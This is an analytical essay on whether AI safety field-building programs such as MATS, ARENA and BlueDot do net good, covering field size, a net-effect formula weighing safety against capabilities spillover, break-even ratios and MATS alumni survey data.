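# Does AI safety field-building do more good than harm? Training programs, alumni careers and capabilities spillover

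## AI safety field-building and the path from first contact to a job

AI safety field-building means bringing people into jobs that aim to reduce large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, and setting up the courses, offices and funds they need. Funders often call it capacity-building. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, counts fellowships, conferences, university groups, shared workspaces, public communication and grantmaking as field-building. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page also lists competitions and teaching material for newcomers.

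Supporters of field-building argue that recruiting others multiplies a researcher's impact. If she persuades one equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety, she nearly doubles her own lifetime contribution, possibly with only a little of her time. Recruiting can multiply harm in the same way if the friend ends up helping a company build more powerful AI sooner.

Safety work means research, policy or support work whose stated aim is to reduce large-scale harm from AI, whether or not it succeeds. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities and drafting rules for the companies that train such models. Capabilities work means work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or speed up their arrival, such as finding a cheaper way to train them. Much of both happens at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic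 and Google DeepMind. People dispute the line between the two because safety work is defined by its aim and capabilities work by its effect, so one project can be both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A critical essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, argues that researchers who gave safety as their reason significantly sped up AI development.

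### From a first book to a job

Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard as a first-year student. He now works at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for field-building at the foundation Coefficient Giving, tells his story and several others in Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She admits to some cherry-picking, so the stories illustrate how people can get from first contact to a job but are weak evidence of how often they do.

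Many people first learn about AI safety through a book, as Wu did, or through an online essay or video. Bergal's recent examples include *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the video channel AI in Context. She warns that a few such works reach very large audiences but most reach hardly anyone.

A university group often comes next. Harvard had no formal AI safety club at the time, so Wu joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Small groups like this seem to have had a large influence. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most shaped their careers. A quarter put a university group among their top four influences, more than named any other program. The foundation found some respondents through field-building organisations, which probably raised that share.

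Someone without a group nearby can start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, the main provider, grew out of reading groups in Cambridge in 2021. It had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and trained 3,500 people in 2024. BlueDot says more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. It also runs in-person programs and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects.

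The next step is learning practical skills. Wu spent a winter at REMIX, a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. The best-known bootcamp today is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which brings engineers to London for four to five weeks and pays for their travel, lodging and meals. Applicants need Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes ARENA more as preparation for a research program than as a research program itself. Engineers could also use this training on a capabilities team.

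After the bootcamp, Wu applied for an internship at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. A newcomer in 2026 would more likely apply for a mentored fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a project for a few months. Stanford students started the largest of these, MATS, as a part-time project. MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort. From autumn 2026 it runs three cohorts a year, and it has added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building (MATS, 2026).

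SPAR and GovAI run fellowships that serve other people. SPAR offers remote research mentorship. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gives each fellow a policy-relevant research project under expert guidance. Its latest winter cohort in Britain ran from January to April 2026, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

Frontier companies also train newcomers. Past members of the Anthropic Fellows Program helped produce Petri, a tool for auditing models. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. The residency requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic (2026) says it wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere." That aim covers AI research in general, though the company seeks applicants who want to make AI safe and beneficial.

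The terms vary a good deal, as these examples from Larkin and Anthropic show:

| Program | Length and place | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | Travel, lodging and meals |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, mainly Berkeley and London | $1,250 a week, housing support, money for computing |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | £15,000, food and travel support |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | Stipend, meals, transport and visas |
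| Astra | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months, San Francisco preferred | Pay equivalent to $350,000–$500,000 a year |

Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that selective full-time programs accept between 3 and 10 percent of applicants and part-time remote programs accept about 20 percent. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants.

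The last stage is getting a job. Wu led the Harvard AI Safety Team and worked with the Alignment Research Center, then applied to AI companies, and several people convinced him to join OpenAI. Others in Bergal's collection went elsewhere. Adam Kaufman joined a Harvard reading group, met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He paused a doctorate to do MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception. By the program's own count, about 80 percent of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, a category that includes safety teams at frontier companies.

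### Who pays, and how large the field is

Philanthropists fund the fellowships, so participants seldom pay anything. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its 11-person capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of grantmakers, puts the foundation's total AI safety giving that year at $400 million. If the two figures cover the same grants, field-building accounted for more than a third of the total.

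Much more AI safety funding is coming. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving is expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's giving is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million, and that of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, from nothing to $250 million. Some of this money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another. The table covers all AI safety grants, and training programs receive only part of that money.

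Nobody has an exact count of the people working on AI safety. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. He estimated a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The 2025 total included 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff.

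Readers of the analysis found both undercounting and overcounting. An academic safety researcher objected that it leaves out people who do safety work at organisations without a safety label, and considered this the larger error. A member of a Cambridge research centre that McAleese had listed with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

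Safety staff at the frontier companies are even harder to count. McAleese counts 105 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her total as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. Both counts are rough, and most of the difference probably comes from which teams each author counted as safety.

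The newest figure comes from an interview that BlueDot Impact published on 20 October 2026, in which its co-founder Dewi Erwan estimated that "something like two to three thousand" people work full time on making AI go well. If McAleese's count of 1,100 had grown 21 percent a year, it would have reached only about 1,350 by then. Either growth has sped up or Erwan counts more kinds of work, and quite possibly both. A range of 2,000 to 3,000 is a reasonable working estimate for late 2026, provided that little depends on it.

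The training programs are very large relative to a field of that size. Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programs, estimated in April 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows during the year. Fellowships for other kinds of work, such as operations and program management, would train about 300. One year's fellows would come close to equalling the field's full-time workforce. The total surely includes some double counting, since Kairos and Constellation describe the standard research career as a progression from BlueDot to ARENA, SPAR, MATS and then a junior post, and anyone who does both SPAR and MATS in one year may be counted twice. Even with a generous allowance for this overlap, the programs train researchers faster than a field growing at McAleese's rate could hire them.

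### The case against the programs

Critics had made their main complaints well before the programs reached this scale. In May 2023 Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, collected them in a post for MATS. He called them real and important concerns and replied to each, chiefly by pointing to how MATS selects and supports its fellows. The charges, in plainer words than his, were these:

1. The programs produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or further training places.
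2. They feed AI hype and progress, because some of the people they encourage end up doing capabilities work.
3. They weaken the field's thinking by bringing in too many people who are naive or who defer too readily to others.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies draw dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for program managers and other generalists often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. If that is right, the field has too many researchers and too few generalists, and most fellowships train researchers. Both organisations were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Demand is also growing. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reported in October that LinkedIn counted 91 percent more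 AI safety vacancies than a year earlier. But LinkedIn's category is broad, and the article's examples include a Google post in child and family safety policy, which few MATS fellows have trained for.

The shortage of safety jobs also adds to the worry about capabilities. People with new machine-learning skills who can't find a safety job can work for other employers, the richest of which build frontier models. The resulting harm is called capabilities spillover, meaning any increase in capabilities work that a safety program causes, whether through people, ideas or publicity. Publicity can have this effect even when no alumni are involved. 80,000 Hours, which recommends field-building as a career, acknowledges that some critics think the field has sped up AI progress by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. It considers bad outcomes much rarer than good ones, but concedes that people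 who stay away from the field are hard to survey.

The complaint about the field's thinking is usually called dilution, meaning that fast growth lowers average skill, motivation or shared understanding. A newcomer who adopts all of a mentor's opinions adds labor but no independent check on whether the mentor is right. That check is very valuable in a young field, where researchers still disagree about which problems matter.

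Counting alumni in safety jobs will not show whether the programs add more safety work than harm, as Wu's case illustrates. He told Bergal that older students at Harvard kept pressing him to apply for things, and that this made him much more likely to attend the bootcamp that led to his later work. If he is right, the group deserves some credit for his career. The amount of credit depends on what he would have done otherwise, whom OpenAI would have hired in his place, and how far alignment work inside a frontier company reduces the danger from its models or helps the company build the next one.

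## How the net effect of a program is calculated

The question of what Wu would have done otherwise applies to every alumnus of every program. A program does good or harm only where its alumni's careers differ from what they would have been without it (the counterfactual), so an alumnus who would have joined a capabilities team anyway does not count against the program.

Adding up these comparisons for everyone who passes through a program gives the following formula:

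> Net effect = (alumni in safety work × share who would not otherwise be there × value of each) − (alumni in capabilities work × share who would not otherwise be there × harm of each) + effects on ideas, publicity and culture

The net effect of a program is N = S·p·v − C·q·h + E, where S and C are numbers of alumni, and p and q are shares between 0 and 1. The value v and the harm h must be in the same unit, such as a change in the probability of an AI catastrophe, for the subtraction to make sense.

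Both v and h should also allow for replaceability, the degree to which an employer would have filled the job equally well with someone else. Suppose an alumna takes a job at Google DeepMind that an engineer nearly as good would otherwise have taken. She adds only the small difference between her work there and what the other engineer would have done, plus whatever that engineer does elsewhere instead.

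E covers every effect that does not pass through an alumnus's job. Bergal's examples of harm, in an appendix to Multiplier's essay, include misrepresenting key ideas to large audiences and putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. A possible benefit is that capabilities researchers who know the safety arguments may take the risks more seriously, though they may also use what they learned to build better products. An estimate of E has to count harms and benefits equally broadly, because counting harms broadly and benefits narrowly can make almost any program look harmful. One commenter on the essay argued that anyone who blames field-building for the founding of the frontier companies must also credit it with the wider movement that warns about AI risk.

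### A worked example

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a program has 100 alumni, of whom 80 do safety work, 10 do capabilities work and 10 do something unrelated. Without the program, 30 percent of the safety group and 50 percent of the capabilities group would not be in that kind of work. E is zero.

The program has then added 80 × 0.3 = 24 safety workers and 10 × 0.5 = 5 capabilities workers, so its net effect is 24v − 5h. That is negative only if one capabilities hire does more than 4.8 times as much harm (h) as one safety hire does good (v).

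The 80-to-10 split is close to the one among MATS alumni. In March 2026 a commenter on Multiplier's essay, who called the program's graduates "our alumni", wrote that eight work in safety for every one in capabilities. An older survey found a smaller share in capabilities, which Kidd reported in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* as 1 percent, or 3 people out of 74 if two late answers are counted. There is much less evidence for the shares of 30 and 50 percent, and the 50 percent figure is deliberately pessimistic.

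Now suppose that 22 of the 80 safety alumni work on safety teams at for-profit AI companies. A critic might argue that these teams help their employers sell more powerful models, and count all 22 as harmful. That leaves 58 alumni in safety, of whom the program added 58 × 0.3 = 17.4. The capabilities group grows to 32, of whom the program added 32 × 0.5 = 16. If one safety hire does as much good as one capabilities hire does harm, the program's net effect is now about as likely to be negative as positive, because the gap of 1.4 is smaller than the likely error in any of the inputs.

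However, the critic both moves the 22 to the harmful side and attributes 50 percent of them to the program instead of 30. The critic's argument doesn't require the second change. If the share stays at 30 percent, the program adds 5 + 6.6 = 11.6 capabilities workers, and its margin is considerably wider.

| How the 22 company safety staff count | Added safety workers | Added capabilities workers | Harm of one capabilities hire, relative to the good of one safety hire, at which the sign flips |
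|---|---|---|---|
| As safety work | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| As capabilities work, 30% added by the program | 17.4 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| As capabilities work, 50% added by the program | 17.4 | 16 | 1.1 |

Surveys of alumni cannot settle which row is right. According to Kidd, MATS alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned). The critic objects to the effect of that work, which a job title does not reveal. A commenter on Multiplier's essay extended the objection beyond company staff to anyone whose alignment methods work on today's models but will fail on much more capable ones. On this view, these people belong in the harmful column because their methods speed up AI without solving the later problem. The commenter no longer held the most extreme version of this view.

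The formula also leaves out the benefit of drawing people into safety work who would otherwise have been building AI. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless, since the median participant was a graduate student in a technical field and only 10 percent were undergraduates. If 6 of the 24 added safety workers would otherwise have done capabilities work, the program has kept six people out of capabilities and put five in. Its net effect would then be positive however harmful capabilities work is, provided the two groups are equally able and the safety work does some good.

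### Putting a value on one safety hire

Several people have tried to estimate v. The Center for AI Safety commissioned models of its own field-building that measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work on robustness to adversarial attack, the standard topic, by a research scientist of standard ability. The modelers weight other people's years up or down by type of researcher, ability and relevance of topic. A program's benefit is the expected number of quality-adjusted years with the program minus the expected number without it.

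By this measure, a student group produced 50 quality-adjusted years for $350,000, while a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, produced 360 for $110,000. The models discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay, so one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time. This greatly lowers the estimated value of programs for undergraduates, who may need that long to finish a doctorate. Someone who expects safety research to become more useful as AI models improve would reverse the discount, which would make student programs look much better.

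The framework gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, and it has no term for capabilities harm. In principle, it could easily include one by giving a negative relevance weight to each year an alumnus spends on capabilities research. As the models stand, a program that sent half its students to build frontier AI systems would score lower than one that sent all of its students into safety, but it could not score below zero.

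*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) has the same gap. Its author, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with the AI model Claude to build a calculator for the value of one early-career safety researcher. The student assumed that the risk of catastrophe falls by 5 percent each time total safety research doubles. A new graduate would have about 3.6 working years before AI became as capable as people. Junior researchers produce less, so those years count as 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, in a field that would have accumulated about 15,000 such years. The student also assumed that 30 percent of this contribution would not have happened otherwise, and called that figure a judgment call. The result was equivalent to giving $5.1 million a year to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends for saving lives cheaply.

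In May 2026 the student added a correction. The calculator's default probability of catastrophe, 0.75 percent, was attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but the group's actual 2022 estimate was 25 percent. The student had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that does not exist. The student warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

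Raising the assumed probability of catastrophe from 0.75 percent to 25 percent would increase the estimate roughly thirtyfold. That would affect how much to spend on a program but not whether the program does net good, because a higher probability increases the harm of capabilities work and the value of safety work in the same proportion.

Commenters noticed that the calculator did not allow for harm. One wrote that much past safety research had probably backfired by making AI easier to commercialize. The student suggested assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling of the field cuts risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises risk by 10 percent. On average, each doubling then cuts risk by 8 percent, so including this chance of harm lowers the estimate by only a fifth.

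Another commenter pointed to the default settings that Rethink Priorities, a research organization, uses for a small project on misalignment. The defaults are a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70 percent chance that it is good. That works out to a 2.5 percent chance of helping and a 1.1 percent chance of hurting. The average effect would be negative if the typical harm were more than 2.3 times as large as the typical benefit.

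### The break-even ratio

Estimates of v and h in absolute terms are so uncertain that it is easier to work with the relation between them. The break-even ratio is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher, or v divided by h. Setting the net effect to zero and ignoring E gives S·p·v = C·q·h. A program therefore does net good when

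> v / h > (C × q) / (S × p)

The right-hand side is the number of capabilities workers the program adds for each safety worker it adds. In the worked example it is 5/24, or about 0.2. If the 22 company staff are counted as capabilities workers instead of safety workers, at the higher share, it is 16/17.4, or about 0.9.

The idea is older than the training programs. Gooen and Shovelain applied it to single research projects in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They calculated how much knowledge about building general AI a project could produce, for each unit of knowledge about making that AI safe, before the project did more harm than good.

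In 2023, MATS estimated that one additional median participant working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. It thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce one to five capabilities researchers, and that the rest of the cohort would far outweigh them if it did. In the discussion of Multiplier's essay, the March 2026 commenter who wrote "our alumni" put the ratio closer to 100 but allowed that 10 "isn't crazy".

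If either estimate is right, the program in the worked example does far more good than harm. At a ratio of 5, the 24 safety workers it added would offset 120 capabilities workers, and it added only 5. In the critic's version, the 17.4 added safety workers would offset 87 capabilities workers, and the program added 16. So to show net harm here, a critic would have to argue both that company safety teams belong on the harmful side and that MATS's ratio is several times too high.

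One of MATS's two reasons for its 2023 figure was that most capabilities researchers work on things with little bearing on the danger from AI, such as image generation. That may be true of the median researcher, but a safety-trained engineer who joins a frontier company's pretraining team is not typical. The average harm per alumnus who works on capabilities could therefore be much greater than MATS's comparison implies.

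The other reason was that safety has more "low-hanging fruit". According to this neglectedness argument, one extra person does more good when fewer people work on a problem, because the most promising ideas are still available. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* turns the argument into a simple model. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In the model, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling of the field does the same amount of good. An ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. With 350 people in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

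In a model of this kind, the value of adding one person to a field is inversely proportional to the number already in it. If capabilities research follows the same pattern, and doubling it does as much harm as doubling safety research does good, the break-even ratio is the number of capabilities researchers divided by the number of safety researchers. For example, if there are ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, the ratio is 10.

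The argument weakens as the safety field grows. With 2,500 people in it instead of 350, the same formula gives 7 microdooms for the next career. Other things equal, field growth since 2023 should have lowered the break-even ratio, but the MATS figure rose at least tenfold. Capabilities research has grown too, but headcount alone would support a ratio of 100 only if there were 250,000 capabilities researchers for those 2,500 safety workers. Olson counted about 28 other employees for each person in safety at four frontier companies, and not all of those others do research. Justifying a ratio of 100 takes some further reason, such as a belief that extra capabilities researchers hardly change the pace of AI, but the commenter gave none.

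### Whether the ratio matters or the speed

Another commenter on Multiplier's essay illustrated the neglectedness argument with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. A program then sends 500 people to each side, a far worse split than any MATS has reported. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7 to 1.

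The arithmetic is right, but some outcomes that few people would welcome count as progress by this measure. A program that added 500 safety researchers and 4,900 capabilities researchers would also improve the ratio, to 9.9 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, while increasing the capabilities workforce by about half.

Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on how safety research gets done. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives once the world has completed a fixed amount of capabilities research, and that the pace of this research is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. At the original pace, dangerous AI is 26 years away, and the 1,000 safety researchers would complete 26,000 person-years of work by then. If the program adds 500 recruits to each side, dangerous AI arrives in 24.8 years, but 1,500 safety researchers complete about 37,000 person-years in that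 time. If person-years are all that count, the program has done a great deal of good. In the case with 4,900 capabilities recruits, dangerous AI arrives in about 17 years, and total safety work is still very slightly higher than without the program.

Some safety work may take many years no matter how many people work on it. The alignment researcher Nate Soares argued this in *A note about differential technological development* against colleagues who justify their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Large teams can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if that gets all 900 parallel person-years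 done, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

With Soares's numbers, the commenter's example leads to the opposite conclusion. The 500 capabilities recruits shortened the time until the danger from 26 years to 24.8, and the slowest work takes 25. The outcome changed from success to failure even though the ratio improved and safety researchers completed 43 percent more person-years.

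*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes between wanting protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology and wanting dangerous technology to arrive later than it otherwise would. Delay is useful in itself when other efforts to reduce the risk are already under way and would get further with more time. Legislation and treaties seem to fit that description at least as well as mathematics does.

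Kidd's own reasoning about the size of the field had the same problem. He once compared alignment to the Apollo program, in which 90,000 scientists and engineers worked for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. Garrett Baker pointed out in a reply that anyone whose calculation omits a term for work that must happen in sequence will always conclude that the field has too few people and should grow.

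Readers of *A note about differential technological development* raised several objections. One asked for numbers, because nearly every action slightly changes when advanced AI arrives, and other effects may be much larger. Another thought practical methods might align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next, so a theory that takes 25 years to develop would be unnecessary. A third observed that engineering projects speed up greatly in wartime, when governments add people. The reply to this was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem with a clear specification.

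For an ordinary cohort, the numbers are fairly reassuring. In the worked example, the program added 5 capabilities workers. If 10,000 people were already doing this work, the additional 5 would bring forward a date 26 years away by about five days. This is probably an overestimate, because research does not speed up in proportion to staff. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* presented people in the field with a scenario of faster AI research, and most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, which a new hire does little to shorten. Soares's objection is much more serious for a program, or a whole field, that changes the pace by months or years. One exceptional alumnus might have that effect, though five typical engineers will not.

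### How one alumnus can outweigh a cohort

The calculations so far give every alumnus in a group the same value or harm, but research careers are very unequal. A second version of the model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that 10 percent of the people do 90 percent of the good, and that a field of 350 lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points in total. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and a worker at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, so more than nine in ten workers are below average.

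This is a problem for MATS's break-even ratio, which compares a median participant with a median capabilities researcher, because a program's total effect depends on means. If harm is as unequally distributed as benefit, the ratio of the means could be much higher or lower than 5 to 10.

In the worked example, with v and h equal, the program's net effect is 24 − 5 = 19 safety workers' worth of good. Suppose one of the five people it added to capabilities finds a much cheaper way to train models, and the discovery does as much harm as 21 safety workers do good. The other four still count for one each. The net effect is then 24 − 4 − 21 = −1, so the cohort has done slightly more harm than good.

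Even if such people are rare, they can make a program's expected effect negative. Suppose each cohort has a 1 percent chance of producing an alumnus who does as much harm as 2,000 safety workers do good, perhaps by founding a new frontier company. Ninety-nine in a hundred cohorts would still have a net effect of +19, but the rare harmful alumnus would subtract an average of 20 per cohort, so the expected effect is −1. An evaluator would be unlikely to detect this risk from past results, because there is an 82 percent chance that 20 cohorts in a row would include no such alumnus.

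A rare success can also dominate a program's net effect. Multiplier reports that Hobbhahn told Bergal Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If he is right, and if Apollo's tests lead even one company to hold back a dangerous model, Hobbhahn could do more good than the rest of his cohort. A program's expected effect therefore depends heavily on whether it is more likely to produce another Apollo or another frontier company, and on how large each would become.

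An average over all alumni, or a survey of a sample of them, is therefore a poor guide to the total. If a quarter of alumni do not answer a survey, the chance that the most influential person is missing is about one in four, and possibly higher if founders have less time for questionnaires. Evaluators can avoid this problem by tracing the founders and senior researchers individually from public records.

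## Where program alumni work

The formula for net effect includes the number of alumni who do safety work and the number who do capabilities work. MATS seems to have released more of these counts than other programs. Its figures for the share of alumni doing capabilities work range from 1.4 percent to roughly 10 percent, mostly because the counts cover different groups of alumni and define capabilities work differently.

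### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people answered, or 46 percent, so the four programs had about 157 alumni. Respondents chose categories to describe their current work:

| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in AI alignment or control | 49% | about 35 |
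| Independent alignment research | 29% | about 21 |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |

MATS adds the top two rows together and reports that 78 percent were doing alignment work, but the people in those rows were in very different positions. An independent researcher usually lives on short grants, and one alumnus who tried it wrote that it was too stressful to continue. Only 54 percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. If those who gave details were typical, about 25 of the 72 respondents had found a job this way, and many of the others had not yet settled into a career.

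MATS first put the capabilities figure at 7 percent, or five people, but later revised it to one person in 72. It removed two people who had not completed the program before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the survey's scope. It also removed two who had first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics.

MATS still described the work of all three alumni within its scope. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did both alignment and pretraining there. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns its general abilities from a very large amount of data, so almost anyone would call it capabilities work. The third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would call safety work.

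In the discussion below the report, MATS calculated that adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1 percent. It called that figure misleading because the calculation leaves out several other alumni who also answered in September or later. That objection is fair, but excluding every late answer leaves out two of the three known cases.

MATS says some respondents on safety teams at the big AI companies ticked both alignment and capabilities. The categories therefore overlap, and they reflect how alumni saw their own work. MATS also reported in 2024 that 3.7 percent of surveyed alumni worked on capabilities. It gave the example of an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier company and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

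With samples this small, the gap between 1.4 and 3.7 percent may be only one or two people. If 8 of the 157 alumni (5 percent) were doing capabilities work, about one in 20 random samples of 72 alumni would include at most one of them.

### Alumni who did not answer

The 72 respondents were not a random sample, because alumni decided for themselves whether to answer. Suppose a share *x* of respondents do capabilities work, and non-respondents are *k* times as likely to do it. Then

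> share of all alumni in capabilities = 0.46 × *x* + 0.54 × *k* × *x*

If *x* is 1.4 percent and *k* is 10, the result is 0.46 × 1.4 + 0.54 × 14, or about 8 percent. That is 1 respondent and about 12 of the 85 alumni who did not answer.

| How much likelier non-respondents are to do capabilities work | Starting from 1 in 72 | Starting from 3 in 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1.4% | 4% |
| 3 times | 3% | 8% |
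| 10 times | 8% | 23% |

Nobody has measured *k*. Alumni who have left safety may be less likely to answer the survey because they feel less attached to the program, and those who build frontier models may expect former colleagues to disapprove. The late answers offer a hint that this matters, because people who are slow to answer a survey often resemble those who never do. Two of the three alumni known to work on capabilities answered late. MATS didn't report how many alumni answered late overall. If 14 did, 14 percent of them worked on capabilities, about ten times the rate in the published statistics. If 40 did, the share was 5 percent.

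However, some alumni with doubts about MATS did fill in the survey. One wrote that the program had left them feeling that they didn't belong in AI safety. Another expected to go into technical research because of MATS and was less than 70 percent sure this was good. A factor of three seems more plausible than a factor of ten, though that is a guess about people who didn't respond.

Non-response also affects the safety figure. The survey confirmed alignment work for only about 56 of the 157 alumni, or 36 percent. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the true share would have been about 57 percent instead of 78.

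### Later counts of MATS alumni

MATS also followed up with the 36 fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. Eighteen replied about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed. Most fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding.

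One person joined a frontier company in a technical job outside safety. The three groups already add up to 18 without a separate category for this person, so MATS either counted the job as partly safety-related or learned of the case in some other way. One person in 18 would be almost 6 percent.

A year later, when MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it reported 446 past fellows and said that about 80 percent of alumni worked in AI safety or security. For autumn 2026, MATS reported 527 alumni but applied the 80 percent figure only to those who had graduated before 2025. The earlier advertisement may have left out this condition. Excluding recent graduates is reasonable because they may still be finishing their projects, but it means the figure covers none of the larger 2025 and 2026 cohorts. The category is also broader than in 2024, when the survey covered alignment and control but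 not security.

Kidd gave a more detailed breakdown in late 2025, in the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He estimated that about 2 percent of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier companies, another 22 percent did safety work at for-profit companies, and very few worked at OpenAI in any role. Applied to all 446 fellows, those shares would be about 9 people in capabilities and 98 in safety at for-profit companies.

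Kidd corrected the second of these estimates. He first wrote that 27 percent were at frontier labs, which a reader said would be very alarming. He meant that 27 percent of the alumni working in safety, or 22 percent of all alumni, were at for-profit companies. These include startups such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research, so the share of all alumni on safety teams at frontier companies must be lower than 22 percent. These figures don't show whether the alumni's work does good.

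The March 2026 comment on Multiplier's essay gives the highest figure for capabilities, one alum for every eight in safety. If 80 percent of alumni work in safety, then 10 percent work in capabilities, or about 45 of 446 fellows. The commenter took the ratio from MATS's "longitudinal" career data, which follow the same people over time. MATS does not seem to have published the counts or explained which jobs it classed as capabilities.

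The eight-to-one ratio may come from a project that MATS mentioned in 2024. Because the survey was incomplete, MATS was looking up each alumnus's employer separately, usually from public information, and planned to share the results. If the ratio comes from that project, non-response should distort it much less than it distorts the survey, which would be a reason to take the ratio seriously even though it was made public only in a comment.

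MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, but the results are of little use for counting where they work. The survey had 123 respondents, about 28 percent of 446 alumni, which is well below the 2024 response rate. In a May 2026 analysis, MATS reported the share of each cohort at a "frontier lab". The combined share is 81 percent, which cannot describe current jobs if Kidd's estimates are even roughly right. That figure probably measures something else, such as interest in working at a frontier lab. The analysis also has no category for capabilities work. MATS (2026) advised against treating the survey as unbiased, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

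### Alumni of nine fellowships

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes the widest dataset, which Christopher Clay compiled alone. He collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and first analyzed them during a summer research project, apparently in 2025. About 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

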